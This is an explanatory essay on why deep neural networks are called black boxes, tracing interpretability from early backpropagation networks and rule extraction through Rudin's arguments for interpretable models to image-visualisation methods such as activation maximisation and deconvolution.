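# Deep networks as black boxes, and the attempts to explain them through visualisation and theory

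## What does it mean to call a deep network a black box?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are close to what the network's makers want. These networks recognise faces, translate between languages, predict the shapes of proteins and drive chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have long called them black boxes, meaning systems that people judge by what goes in and what comes out because they cannot see the inner workings or do not understand them. The label fits awkwardly, since anyone who has a network's file can print every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic. What remains hidden depends on what the speaker means by "black box".

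### Neurons, layers and training

Deep networks are built from neurons, also called units. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) explain that a neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and puts the total through a simple fixed function. Perhaps the most common such function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For example, with inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5, the total is 0.1 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

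Neurons are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each neuron takes all the activations of the previous layer as input, each with its own weight, and passes its own activation to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is deep. Without ReLU or a similar nonlinear function, a deep network could compute no more than a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

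Designers choose this arrangement. They do not choose the weights, which start out random. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples fall from the right ones. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the output and computes the gradient of the loss, which records, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

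θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. The computer repeats this update thousands or millions of times. No one ever writes down what a particular neuron should do.

Convolutional networks, the usual design for images during most of the 2010s, use fewer weights by reusing them. A neuron takes its input from a small patch of the picture, say three pixels by three, and the network applies the same few weights at every position. A set of weights that detects a vertical edge in one corner therefore detects it everywhere, producing a map of where the edge occurs. Later layers process these maps in the same way, so each of their neurons draws on a larger region of the original picture.

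Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Its characteristic operation is attention, which the lecture notes *Transformers* describe as a learned weighted average. Each token's list takes in information from the other tokens, in proportions that depend on the content of the text. Ordinary layers of neurons then process each token's list separately. After many rounds of attention and these layers, the network gives a probability for every possible next token. The design works with hundreds of billions of weights.

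### A network small enough to read

Exclusive-or is a rule for two inputs, each of them 0 or 1. The answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron of the early type, the perceptron, cannot compute it. A perceptron in effect draws one straight line across the plane of possible inputs and gives 1 on one side of it, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side with (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution that they take from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

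```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y  = h1 − 2·h2
```

There are only four possible inputs, so a reader can check them all.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 stays at zero unless both are on. The output equals the count, except when both inputs are on, when h2 cancels the count and the output is zero. This is a full explanation of the network, but different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling the weights and bias of h2 and changing the −2 in the last line to −1 leaves every output the same.

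None of this is possible with billions of weights. Nobody can list every possible input, because even a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Nobody can follow the arithmetic either, since a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than three thousand years to use each of 100 billion weights once. The worst loss is the short descriptions of what each neuron does. "h1 counts the inputs" could replace a line of arithmetic because somebody chose those weights for a purpose. Training doesn't produce such explanations, and a given neuron may have no short, true description.

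### Secrecy, complexity and missing theory

People who call a deep network a black box may mean that they have no access to its weights. Others mean that they have the weights but cannot follow the network's computation because it is too complex. Still others mean that no theory explains why training produces a network that works.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep networks tend to be the first kind. As an example of a proprietary tool, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites one that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that its workings are not too complicated to understand.

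The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a stricter definition of opacity, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) applies to deep networks. A process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if their nature makes it impossible for them to know every relevant element of it. On this definition, opacity depends on who is trying to understand the process. Besides a network's size, its internal representations may make it opaque. Humphreys and Rafael Alvarado suggested in 2017 that some of these representations may match no concept people have words for, and asked whether some might remain permanently unknowable.

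Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory, but in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* they call present understanding primitive and note that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) states that no systematic mathematical theory yet explains how large networks form internal concepts, why certain capabilities appear abruptly, or which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale.

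Publishing a network's weights makes its internals visible but does not explain them. Someone who uses a language model through a company's interface can only send and receive text, as Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, whereas someone who has the weights can read its internal state layer by layer. Biologists are in roughly the same position with the worm *C. elegans*. They have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. The trading firm Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle in which solvers received a complete network, including its weights, and had to work out its purpose. The network output 0 for almost every input, and the firm published the puzzle without being sure that anyone could solve it.

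### What needs explaining, and the trouble with "interpretable"

Calling a network a black box also doesn't specify what needs explaining. A person whose loan application fails wants to know the reason for a single decision. An engineer hunting a fault wants to know what some internal part does, such as a neuron or a group of neurons. A theorist may instead ask why training on a set of examples produced a network that also handles new ones. We can answer the first two questions for the exclusive-or network. The input (1,1) gives 0 because 2 − 2·1 = 0, and the part called h2 detects that both inputs are on. This example can't show anything about learning, because a person set the weights by hand. Answering one of these questions may not help with another. A catalogue of neurons won't tell the loan applicant what to change, and neither will a law that predicts the average error of trained networks.

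Researchers often say that they want networks to be interpretable, but they mean different things by the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the literature and found that researchers wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, including trust, fairness and clues about causes in the world, and that few of them defined it. Lipton divided the meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Post-hoc explanations can be captions, pictures or lists of similar past cases.

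Transparency itself takes three forms. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the entire calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. The third form, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which is a single weighted sum, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning. The exclusive-or network is simulatable and decomposable. A large language model is not simulatable, and much current research investigates whether anyone can decompose it into meaningful parts.

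These distinctions undermine the usual view that linear models are more transparent than deep networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no more simulatable than a network, and a compact network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Individual weights can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. People fail all the transparency tests too. They offer post-hoc explanations of their decisions, which may have little to do with how they reached them. Lipton mentions university admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often disguised discrimination. A method tuned to produce satisfying explanations of a network could likewise produce ones that have little to do with how the network reached its decisions.

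Lipton asked only that anyone who claims a model is interpretable say in which sense. This practice has not fully caught on. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the term ill-defined, and sorts its own models by Lipton's three forms of transparency.

### The quarrel over the label

"Understanding" is just as hard to define, and the argument about it is angrier. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people outside the field are right to be concerned when they learn that developers do not understand their own systems. Ordinary software does something because a programmer wrote it to do so. When a language model summarises a financial document, Amodei writes, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why" it chooses certain words over others. He repeats his co-founder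 Chris Olah's remark that such systems are grown more than they are built. Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, as a gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis, but the resulting mechanism is hard to predict or explain. In a footnote, he compares the situation to economies and snowflakes, which people understand in principle but not in detail.

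Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think this way of talking is a blunder, and possibly a malicious one. They object to applying mysterianism, the doctrine that the human mind cannot be understood, to machines that people made. They argue that scientists know the structure of networks "because we designed and built them", and also know what each network is for and which function, from inputs to target outputs, it has to approximate. A network may behave unpredictably, but so may any computational system, from a pendulum to a database, and experts still understand those. On their account, these claims use "understanding" in a non-technical sense, as part of a story that sells artificial intelligence by making it mysterious.

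The facts that Guest and colleagues list are not in dispute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a 2023 passage in which Anthropic's researchers concede the main one, that they understand the mathematics of the trained network exactly but do not understand why it leads to the behaviour they see. The blogger SE Gyges likewise writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people understand the mathematics of making networks, which they need to write the code, but not how the finished networks do what they do.

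The disagreement is easier to see with a distinction drawn by the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the task an information-processing system performs, its physical or mathematical parts, and the procedure by which the parts perform the task. The list by Guest and colleagues covers the task and the parts. Amodei's complaint is about the procedure, which knowing the other two does not reveal. *Automation Without Understanding* describes how researchers trained a small network on modular arithmetic, in which addition wraps round like the hours on a clock. They knew the task and every component, but they discovered only by taking the trained network apart that it added numbers by turning them into rotations about a circle, a method nobody had taught it and its designers had not anticipated.

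A single neuron is easy to understand, but understanding it doesn't explain what a billion neurons do together. Exclusive-or is a small example. A perceptron provably cannot compute it, but a few neurons in two layers can. A pendulum's motion may also be hard to forecast, but its equation is short and shows which quantities matter. The equation of a trained network includes all of its billions of weights, and writing it out explains very little.

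Guest and colleagues are more convincing about how mystery is used. The fact that nobody has traced a procedure is not evidence that it involves a mind, or anything beyond arithmetic. *The Black Box Myth*, from the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, similarly argues that the industry turns what it does not know into self-mythology, but it accepts that exactly how models produce their text is unknown and a valid subject for research. That claim is weaker than the one Guest and colleagues make, and easier to defend.

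Simon and colleagues, who want to build a physics-like theory of training, don't fully agree with either camp. They write that nothing about the learning process is hidden, because the update rule is explicit and an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. Few sciences allow such complete measurement. They see the central challenge as complexity rather than opacity, because architecture, data, task and learning rule interact nonlinearly and involve enormous numbers of quantities at once. Some of that complexity comes from the data rather than the network, since researchers can look at every example in a training set and still have no simple description of what the examples have in common.

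## Why did researchers accept networks they could not explain?

Alan Turing described the problem decades before researchers built large networks. In an essay on whether machines can think, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and remarked that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He wrote that someone using a computer for ordinary calculation wants a clear mental picture of its state at every moment, but a teacher can manage without one because the pupil's behaviour may still be predictable to some extent.

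Turing didn't think this counted against learning machines, but it put other people off. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives it as one reason machine learning caught on slowly. He also describes how Marvin Minsky steered AI funding in the 1970s towards symbolic programs, whose logic a person had written. When neural networks came back in the 1980s, many of the people training them were psychologists and brain scientists, who looked inside the networks because they wanted to know what a network would learn on its own.

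### Networks that people could read

The paper that made backpropagation famous includes a network almost as easy to read as the exclusive-or example, although nobody chose its weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained it to detect whether a row of six inputs, each 0 or 1, reads the same in both directions. It has two hidden neurons, A and B, and an output neuron that should be on for symmetrical rows only. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, the hidden neurons had these weights:

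```
position      1      2      3   |    4      5      6
A           14.2   −3.6    7.2  |  −7.2    3.6  −14.2
B          −14.2    3.6   −7.1  |   7.1   −3.6   14.2
```

Each weight has a counterpart on the other side of the centre, equal in size and opposite in sign. For the symmetrical row 101101, A receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and B's total is also zero. Both have a negative bias, so both stay off, and the output neuron, which has a positive bias, is on. For 101100 the last term is missing, so A receives 14.2, comes on and turns the output neuron off. B comes on and turns it off for rows that give A a negative total.

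The sizes of the weights also matter. They are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible left halves gives a different total, which only its mirror image can cancel. If all the weights were the same size, 100100 would also add up to zero, and the network would wrongly call it symmetrical.

Rumelhart and his co-authors trained another network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to produce the right relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input, so nothing in the input indicated nationality or age. Of the six hidden neurons that received these inputs, one came to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and another the branch of the family. The researchers left four of the 104 facts out of training, and the network got those right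 too. To make the weights easier to interpret, they shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only the useful ones stayed large.

Bigger networks were harder to interpret. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English, had 18,629 weights. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one using 80 hidden neurons. A few of these neurons had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several patterns. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) therefore averaged the hidden activations for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, and used a program to group the averages by similarity. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Vowels were grouped mainly by letter, and consonants more by sound.

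Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated this with three networks that started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the groupings were nearly the same. They could not find neurons with the same function in different networks, and concluded that researchers must look to groups of neurons for whatever stays constant across networks.

Sejnowski also worked with Paul Gorman on networks that distinguished sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. The problem was small, with only 208 echoes, and trained human listeners got between 88% and 97% right. Gorman and Sejnowski related the hidden neurons' weights to acoustic properties of the echoes, such as their bandwidth and how they began and died away.

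Not everyone found such analyses satisfying. Shultz and Elman observed that diagrams of weights occasionally give insights, but that often their most notable features are how complex the pattern is and how much it varies between networks trained on the same problem. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wrote that if you open up a network, as with a brain, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They proposed to judge each neuron or input by removing it:

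relevance = error without it − error with it

In one test, the first of four inputs was enough to give the right answer every time, and none of the others had any real relevance. Yet the trained weights on the four inputs averaged 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, roughly following how strongly each input was correlated with the answer. Someone reading the weights would have overestimated the importance of the second input.

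### Turning a network into rules

Mozer and Smolensky hoped to describe a network by a few rules instead of an enormous number of weights, and in the 1990s rule extraction became a research field of its own. Its basic method treats every neuron as either on or off. Suppose a neuron has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1, with weights 3, 3, 3 and 0.5 and a bias of −5, and is on when the total is above zero. A program tries combinations of inputs and keeps the smallest ones that turn the neuron on. Any two of a, b and c are enough, because 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. One of them with d is not, because 3 + 0.5 − 5 = −1.5, so the rules leave out d. The program then does the same for the next layer, whose inputs are the neurons it has just described, and substitutes the earlier rules into the later ones until its rules lead from the network's inputs to its output.

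Together, the three rules in this example mean that the neuron is on when at least two of a, b and c are on. This can be written as a single rule, called an M-of-N rule. Describing a neuron that needs any five of ten inputs takes 252 ordinary rules but only one M-of-N rule. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik found such rules by sorting a neuron's weights into groups of similar size, giving every weight in a group the same value, and removing groups too weak to affect the result.

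The search was the slow part. Twenty binary inputs have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer checking a million a second gets through in about a second. Sixty inputs would take it some 36,000 years. A clever program can skip many combinations, but too many remain. Even if each of the 150,528 values in the colour photograph mentioned earlier could only be 0 or 1, the number of combinations would have more than 45,000 digits. Rules about single pixels would be of little use anyway. The method also assumes that a hidden neuron is either on or off, whereas real ones are often in between.

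Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided the search by not looking inside the network. Their program, TREPAN, feeds inputs to the network and fits a decision tree to the outputs. A decision tree is a series of tests, each of which sends a case down one branch or another until it reaches a classification.

TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's own answers, because the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes. It then grows the tree one test at a time, always at the point where the tree could improve most. It finds that point by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data in the lower branches, so TREPAN generates new cases that would reach the branch and has the network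 classify them. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. It starts with the best test of a single input and tries to extend it into an M-of-N test. A branch ends when nearly all its cases get the same answer, and in the experiments the tree could have at most 15 tests.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and identifying the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. Fidelity is the share of new cases on which TREPAN's tree agreed with the network.

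| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees TREPAN copied from networks were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data, so the networks had learned patterns that C4.5 missed and that a small tree could still mostly represent. But on the promoter problem the tree disagreed with the network in about one case in seven, and nothing in the tree shows which cases those are. TREPAN also generates cases by drawing the value of each input separately, so some cases may combine values that never occur together. These networks were small, with at most 40 hidden neurons in a single layer.

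Craven and Shavlik counted it as an advantage that TREPAN "simply uses the network as a black box", because the method therefore works on any kind of model. For the same reason, the tree it produces describes the network's outputs and may not resemble how the network computes them.

### The van that followed the grass

Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a network called ALVINN that learned to steer a vehicle by watching a person drive for a few minutes. One version took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and had five hidden neurons, connected to 30 outputs for different steering directions. A central claim of *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) was that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and Pomerleau supported it with diagrams. A typical hidden neuron had positive weights from a road-shaped area on the left of the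 image and to the outputs for a sharp left turn. If the road appeared on the left, the neuron steered the vehicle back towards it.

Even so, the network surprised Pomerleau on a drive in 1991. The vehicle came to a bridge and suddenly swerved, and he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel, as he recalled 25 years later for Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* He had to test the network's responses to many images to find the cause. It had been using the roadside grass to tell which way the road went, and the bridge had none.

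On most roads the grass and the road run in the same direction, so no one could tell from good driving which of the two the network was following. A diagram of the weights doesn't easily settle the question either, because the edge of the road is also the edge of the grass. Pomerleau found the wrong cue only because something had already gone wrong and he knew where to start looking.

### Theorems, predictions and a contest

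Researchers went on using networks they could not explain, and mathematics gave them some encouragement. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved what are now called universal approximation theorems. Take any continuous function f on a bounded region of inputs, and any error ε above zero, however small. Then there is a network with one hidden layer that stays within that error everywhere in the region:

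|f(x) − Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε

Each term of the sum is one hidden neuron with weights wᵢ, bias bᵢ and output weight aᵢ, and σ is a fixed S-shaped function used in place of ReLU. Minsky and Papert had shown what a single perceptron could not do, but these theorems showed that networks with enough hidden neurons have no such limits. They guarantee that a suitable network exists, but they don't establish how many neurons a task needs, whether training will find the right weights, or what the neurons will compute.

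The statistician Leo Breiman published the best-known defence of black boxes, "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", in 2001. He was an unlikely defender, since he had helped to invent CART, a method for learning decision trees that Bau presents as a classic of interpretable machine learning. Breiman complained that nearly all statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature produces the data and then drew conclusions from its coefficients. Those conclusions were wrong whenever the formula was. He belonged to a small minority who treated nature's mechanism as unknown, looked for any algorithm that predicted well, and tested it on data that had not been used to fit it.

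Breiman accepted that accurate models could be hard to interpret. He rated single decision trees very highly for interpretability, but random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, predicted far better and were almost impossible to interpret. He also doubted that the simple models deserved people's trust. Someone who picks the best five out of 30 variables for a linear model chooses among about 140,000 sets, and many of those sets may fit almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Bradley Efron, another leading statistician, replied that at first sight the paper looked like an argument against scientific insight and in favour of black boxes with many settings to adjust.

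In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The contest allowed five guesses per picture and scored programs only on their errors. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of pictures, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million pictures, and classical theory gave little reason to expect a network with so many more weights than examples to work on new pictures. But the margin was too large to dismiss, and within a few years most computer-vision researchers had switched to deep networks.

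Bau calls AlexNet an earthquake for interpretability because it persuaded engineers that they could make large gains by giving up models designed for people to understand. It also gave them a reason to study trained networks, and the first pictures of what their neurons respond to soon followed.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin thinks it is a mistake to accept unexplained networks wherever a model affects someone's liberty or health. In her 2019 journal paper against explaining black boxes, she argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the network in every case would be an equally good model, so nobody would need the network. If the explanation doesn't always match, it is sometimes wrong about the network, and the person affected can't tell when. TREPAN's results fit her argument fairly well. On all four problems, its tree was within three percentage points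 of the network's accuracy, so a hospital might reasonably prefer to use the tree alone, although the network had to be trained first to produce it.

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. She and her colleagues found that a few rules about age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. Breiman had concluded from the Rashomon effect that none of the many equally good models could be trusted to explain the data. Rudin uses the same effect to argue for interpretable models. She expects at least one of the many to be simple enough to understand, and she wants people to look for it before they deploy a black box.

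A case from medicine supports her. In the 1990s Rich Caruana and colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned rules from the same data produced one according to which asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. The researchers could delete a bad rule, but they had no way of knowing what else the network had picked up, so they did not use it on patients. In 2015 Caruana's group returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input:

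y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

The model also included curves for some pairs of inputs. It was about as accurate as the best black boxes tested, and anyone could see the effect of asthma in the curve for asthma.

The philosopher Alex John London defended black boxes in 2019 by arguing that careful testing matters more than explanation. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. That describes medicine fairly, but a test covers only the conditions it includes, and Pomerleau's network had driven well until it reached a bridge. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that people trust their brains all the time without knowing how they work. That is true, but people have long experience of how other people fail and very little of how networks fail.

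A more serious difficulty is that Rudin's best evidence comes from tables, where a column such as "age" has a clear meaning, unlike a single pixel, which means almost nothing by itself. Stéphane Mallat, an applied mathematician, suggested to the same magazine that some things can't be put into words. Doctors, he said, need 20 years of training because the information "is just not in books". Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training examples ("this bird's head looks like that one"), and these classifiers are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks on some tasks. But a deep network still computes the resemblance, so people can inspect only the last step.

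Evidence on accuracy since then has not entirely favoured Rudin. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a transformer for tables with up to 10,000 rows, which predicted better than collections of decision trees, long the standard choice. This doesn't refute her argument, because the difference on a given table may be too small to justify a black box, and only a comparison on that table can show whether it is. Her case is much weaker for language. Bau notes that less transparent methods were already outperforming decision trees there around the turn of the century, and in 2026 no interpretable model comes close to a large language model. In November 2025 researchers at OpenAI tried a compromise by training small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. They could then identify the few parts that carried out a simple task, but these models needed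 far more computing than ordinary ones of the same ability.

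## Can pictures show what a neuron responds to?

The weights of a neuron in the first layer of an image network apply directly to pixels, so researchers can display them as a small image, which often looks like an edge or a blob of colour. The weights of deeper neurons don't correspond to pixels, so researchers describe these neurons by the images that excite them. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used a similar approach to study cells in the visual cortex of cats, recording which patterns of light made the cells fire.

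### Finding an image or making one

The simplest way to see what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. In a convolutional network, researchers usually treat all the positions that share a set of weights as one neuron. If a neuron's top nine images all contain dogs' faces, it presumably responds to dogs' faces, but it could instead be responding to the eyes, fur or wet noses in those images. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, noted that it is hard to tell by inspection which part of an image matters, or how many images to look at.

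They proposed making an image from scratch, a method they called activation maximisation. In its general form it looks for

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x, R(x) is a penalty on images that look wrong in some way, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the image for which the expression is largest. This image is found by gradient ascent, which works much like training, except that it starts with random pixels, keeps the weights fixed and changes the image step by step to increase the expression.

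Some limit on the image is necessary. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, and no bias. Doubling both inputs doubles the total, so there is no best input. Instead of using a penalty, Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. With a norm of 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. These inputs are in the same ratio as the weights, so for a first-layer neuron the method returns the weights as a picture.

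No such shortcut exists for deeper neurons, and gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum rather than finding the strongest response. Erhan and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images, starting from nine random images for each neuron. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. When they fed the patterns back into the network, each one mostly excited the neuron they had made it for.

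In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used both methods on a far larger network, with a billion weights. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines, using unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Then they searched for the neuron that best separated cats' faces from other images. The optimised image for this neuron was a blurred but recognisable cat's face, and the neuron became famous as the "cat neuron".

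The cat neuron was a weaker detector than its fame suggests. It classified 74.8% of test images correctly, while answering "no cat" every time would have been right for 64.8%. The best neuron for human faces classified 81.7% correctly. When the researchers removed images with faces from the training set, that figure fell to 72.5%, no better than comparing each test image with a well-chosen patch from the training data. So the network had learned about faces from examples. But the picture of the cat doesn't show how often the neuron was wrong, because a neuron's best input doesn't reveal what else excites it.

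### Running the network backwards

The year after AlexNet's victory, Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) examined what the layers of such networks respond to. Their method, the deconvolutional network, starts from a real image and traces one activation back to the pixels that produced it.

The researcher passes the image through the network, picks one activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. The deconvolutional network then undoes each layer in turn. Many layers include pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so the method records where that activation was and puts the value back there. It then applies ReLU and uses the layer's weights in reverse to spread each value over the positions that fed into it. The result, at the pixel level, is a rough picture of the parts of the image that caused the activation.

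Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest activations of each neuron they examined. In the second layer they found corners and combinations of edges and colours, in the third textures such as mesh, in the fourth dogs' faces and birds' legs, and in the fifth whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses. The nine images for one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass in the background. Pomerleau had discovered something similar only after a near-crash. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of some images with a grey square, and the neuron's activation dropped sharply when the square hid the region highlighted in the reconstruction.

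The pictures also led to a better network. AlexNet's first-layer neurons look at patches of 11 by 11 pixels, spaced four pixels apart. Zeiler and Fergus saw that these neurons responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and that the wide spacing caused artefacts in the second layer. They reduced the patches to 7 by 7 and the spacing to two, and the share of validation images for which all five of the network's guesses were wrong fell from 18.1%, in their copy of AlexNet, to 16.5%. This is some of the best evidence for visualisation, because the error rate doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the pictures. But it is evidence that the pictures helped find a design flaw, and it doesn't establish whether "dog's face" is the right description of a neuron.

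### Why optimised images need help

Without a good penalty, activation maximisation on a large network produces images that look like static, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a neuron's total depends on each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, nobody would notice a change of 0.01 in each. But if every change is in the direction that raises the total, together they add 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Gradient ascent makes such changes. Researchers call the results adversarial patterns because they mean nothing to a person but strongly affect the network.

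A penalty on large pixel values stops them from growing without limit, but it doesn't prevent static. For that, researchers often use total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ [(pixel to the right − pixel)² + (pixel below − pixel)²]^(β/2)

A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 contains three jumps and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 only one, so the penalty is lower for even patches than for speckle. With an exponent of β = 1, going from 0 to 1 adds the same penalty in a single jump as in four equal steps. With β = 2, the jump adds 1 and the four steps add only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so edges tend to blur. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, found that β = 1 left bright spikes in their images, and that β = 2 removed the spikes but washed the images out.

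Another remedy is to shift or rotate the image slightly at random before every step. Static excites the neuron only if each pixel is in exactly the right place, whereas an eye or a wheel still excites it after a small move. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several penalties of this general kind and got clearer pictures than earlier work had. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used a second network, trained to generate realistic images, to keep the search close to things that look like photographs. The results were much easier to recognise but depended more on the generator. When an optimised dog has a glossy coat, it is hard to know whether the neuron responds to the gloss or the generator added it.

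Mahendran and Vedaldi needed these penalties for a different purpose. They wanted to know how much of an image a whole layer retains, so they took the layer's activations for a photograph x₀, written Φ(x₀), and searched for any image with nearly the same activations:

x* = argmin [‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)]

Several layers of a network like AlexNet kept enough information to reconstruct the photograph accurately, though later layers kept less of the exact layout. From the 1,000 numbers that the network computes just before its final probabilities, the method produced five visibly different images that gave practically the same output. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to do the reconstruction and recovered colours and rough outlines even from the final probabilities. Such experiments establish what information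 is present in a layer, but not that later layers use it, and some of the detail may come from the penalty or the second network.

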